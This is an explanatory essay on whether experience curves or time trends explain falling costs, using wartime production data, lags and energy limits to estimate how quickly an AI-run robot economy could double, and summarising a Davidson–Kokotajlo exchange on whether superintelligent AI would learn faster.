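Even where costs have fallen steadily, it is hard to know whether production caused the fall. If a product's output doubles every three years and its cost halves every nine, its experience curve shows cost halving with every three doublings of output. The curve would look the same if scientific progress unrelated to output had lowered the cost. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially for almost every technology, so Wright's law and a simple time trend gave similar forecasts. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that cumulative production grows even more smoothly than yearly production, so its effect is even harder to distinguish from that of time.

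Forecasters were still comparing the two explanations in late 2026. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares three versions of Wright's law with one time trend for solar costs in different countries.

If robot output suddenly began doubling every year instead of every three, the cost would halve in three years under Wright's law but would still take nine under the time trend. Nagy and colleagues' data included no such sudden acceleration.

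Davidson and Hadshar think robot technology now becomes twice as efficient every one to four years. If that improvement depended only on the passage of time, and robots started out doubling once a year, they would double 30 times in 4 to 11 years. By then each doubling would take two and a half weeks to two months, instead of 9 hours.

The Second World War is a better test, because military demand made production rise suddenly and then fall. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, collected wartime American data on ships, aircraft, vehicles and other military goods. At Ford, monthly production of one armoured car peaked in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the labour needed for each car kept falling. Across all their data, they attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to a time trend.

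From their estimates of the effect of experience alone, we can work out how many doublings would halve the cost, and what 30 doublings would do to a doubling time of one year:

| Wartime data | Share of the fall due to time | Doublings that halve the cost | Doubling time after 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of labour per unit | 33 percent | between 4 and 5 | 4 days |
| Contract prices | 54 percent | 9 | 6 weeks |
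| Unit costs of over 500 products | 60 percent | 18 | 4 months |

Two of the three results, 9 and 18, are well outside Davidson and Hadshar's range of one to five. Neither is a reliable figure for robots, because the contract-price estimate is statistically weak and products differed widely. Still, the wartime data suggest that experience alone might shorten doublings to weeks or months rather than hours.

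However, a time trend includes the effects of research and of ideas borrowed from other industries, and AI could greatly speed up both. Lafond and colleagues cite a study of chemical products which found that falling costs tracked rising production most closely when the company had run a research project to improve how the product was made. If research causes the fall in costs, AI might reduce them even before production increases.

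That research would have to fit into less and less time. At three doublings per halving, engineers would have only about two days for the last halving in Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. In that time they would have to redesign machines throughout the economy, test them and start making them. A speaker in an Epoch AI discussion argued that adding people and computers can't speed up research without limit, because big projects are hard to divide among people who barely understand one another's work. The economist Phil Trammell replied that language, writing and the internet have made collaboration faster. AI systems might coordinate much better than people, but they would still have to wait for the results of physical tests.

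### When cheaper machines don't speed up growth

Past cost reductions have not always made it easier for an economy to copy itself. American companies cut their costs after 1947 by replacing workers with machinery, but doing so lowered the growth rate that *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* calculates.

Some wartime learning was probably of this kind. Lafond and colleagues cite research finding that shipyards building Liberty cargo ships needed less labour mostly because they had more equipment. In their own data, labour per unit fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of production, while unit costs fell by only about 7 percent. Part of the gap arises because the labour figures come mostly from aircraft, which were improving unusually fast. A robot economy would already have very cheap labour, so learning that mainly saves labour would speed up its growth very little.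 Its engineers would try to save machinery instead, and these experience curves don't show how well that would work.

Different parts of a project also become cheaper at different rates. Atouife and Jenkins studied plants that split water into hydrogen and oxygen, where most of the capital cost is for supporting equipment, engineering and construction. They note that in solar power, such costs have often fallen more slowly than the cost of the panels, partly because builders in one country may learn little from projects in another.

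A small share of the cost that falls slowly can eventually determine most of the doubling time. Suppose that nine-tenths of the cost of copying an economy halves every three doublings, and the other tenth halves every ten doublings. After 30 doublings, the economy would double in 5 days, compared with 9 hours if all costs halved every three doublings. If that tenth never became cheaper, doubling would take about five weeks. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that their estimate leaves out factories, machines and infrastructure, any of which could hold back growth. Engineers could sometimes design around the slowest part, as when a wire maker switches from copper to aluminium.

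### Lags and energy

Cheaper machines also help less if construction takes as long as before. Suppose an economy doubles every year and the cost of its machines then falls a thousandfold, but the lag stays the same. The lag formula gives these doubling times:

| Lag | Doubling time after the fall in cost |
|---|---|
| None | 9 hours |
| 1 month | 7 days |
| 3 months | 16 days |
| 6 months | 27 days |

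A constant lag has much less effect on the total time, because the early doublings are slow anyway. If the doubling time halves every three doublings, a three-month lag would lengthen the full 30 doublings from six years to about eight.

Learning would also have to reduce the energy needed to make equipment. If that stayed at 100 megajoules per kilogram, doubling every 9 hours would require about 2,200 watts per kilogram, hundreds of times what today's equipment generates or uses. Even Binder's thin solar power system could not double that fast.

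A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 3 going faster* suggests using smaller machines throughout the economy. The reader estimated that a machine shop could copy itself in about a year, and that most industrial processes run five times as fast in machines a fifth of the size. Together with round-the-clock work and less durable equipment, this would cut the doubling time to about five weeks. The small machines would first multiply and then build full-sized ones. The reader admits that ovens and electric motors don't follow the rule. Industry depends on both, so the fivefold gain is probably too high for the whole economy.

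### Whether superintelligent AI would learn faster

In the comments on Davidson and Hadshar's note, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that the number of doublings per halving should depend on who is learning. He argued that superintelligent AI could learn more from each experiment than people do, so it should need fewer doublings.

Davidson replied that faster learning would give a one-time gain but wouldn't make the learning curve steeper. If AI learned ten times as much from each robot as people do, it would learn from 10 billion robots what people would learn from 100 billion. Costs would drop when AI took over, but after that each doubling would lower them by the same percentage as before.

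Kokotajlo asked whether this would also work in reverse. If rich parents paid a group of mediocre ten-year-olds to build robots, would the children match Tesla's quality and price after making ten times as many? Davidson thought they would probably get stuck much earlier. He suggested that people and superintelligent AI might follow the same curve, but that AI could continue along it after people reached their limit.

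Kokotajlo also predicted that experience curves would have different slopes at different car companies. Lafond and colleagues cite some evidence for this from shipbuilding, a 1945 study in which the rate of cost reduction varied more between shipyards than between types of ship within a yard. Davidson accepted that slopes could differ for a while, but thought they would converge over several orders of magnitude.

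Davidson's reason was that a permanent difference in the slope of the learning curve would have extreme consequences. If people needed three doublings of production to halve costs and AI needed one, AI would learn as much from a thousandfold increase in production as people would from a billionfold increase. That means learning about a million times as much from each robot, and the ratio would keep growing as production increased. Kokotajlo answered that such ratios do occur, giving the example that modern engineers can build a safe rope bridge at the first attempt, while ancient builders may have needed a thousand failures. Davidson agreed that AI might discover something as useful as the scientific method and learn 10,000 times as much per robot as people do, but he was unsure whether this would look like one huge gain or a steeper curve.

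The size of the gain affects the speed of growth more than which of them is right about the slope. If costs halve every three doublings, learning ten times as much per robot would cut costs by a factor of 2.2 and the longest total time from 6 years to 2.8. Learning 10,000 times as much would cut costs by a factor of 22 and the longest total time to about 3 months, if the whole gain came at the start. With a permanently steeper curve, where costs halve every doubling, the total would be up to 2 years. These figures assume no lag. With a constant three-month lag, an economy that started with the 10,000-fold gain would take about seven weeks for its first doubling, instead of 17 days.
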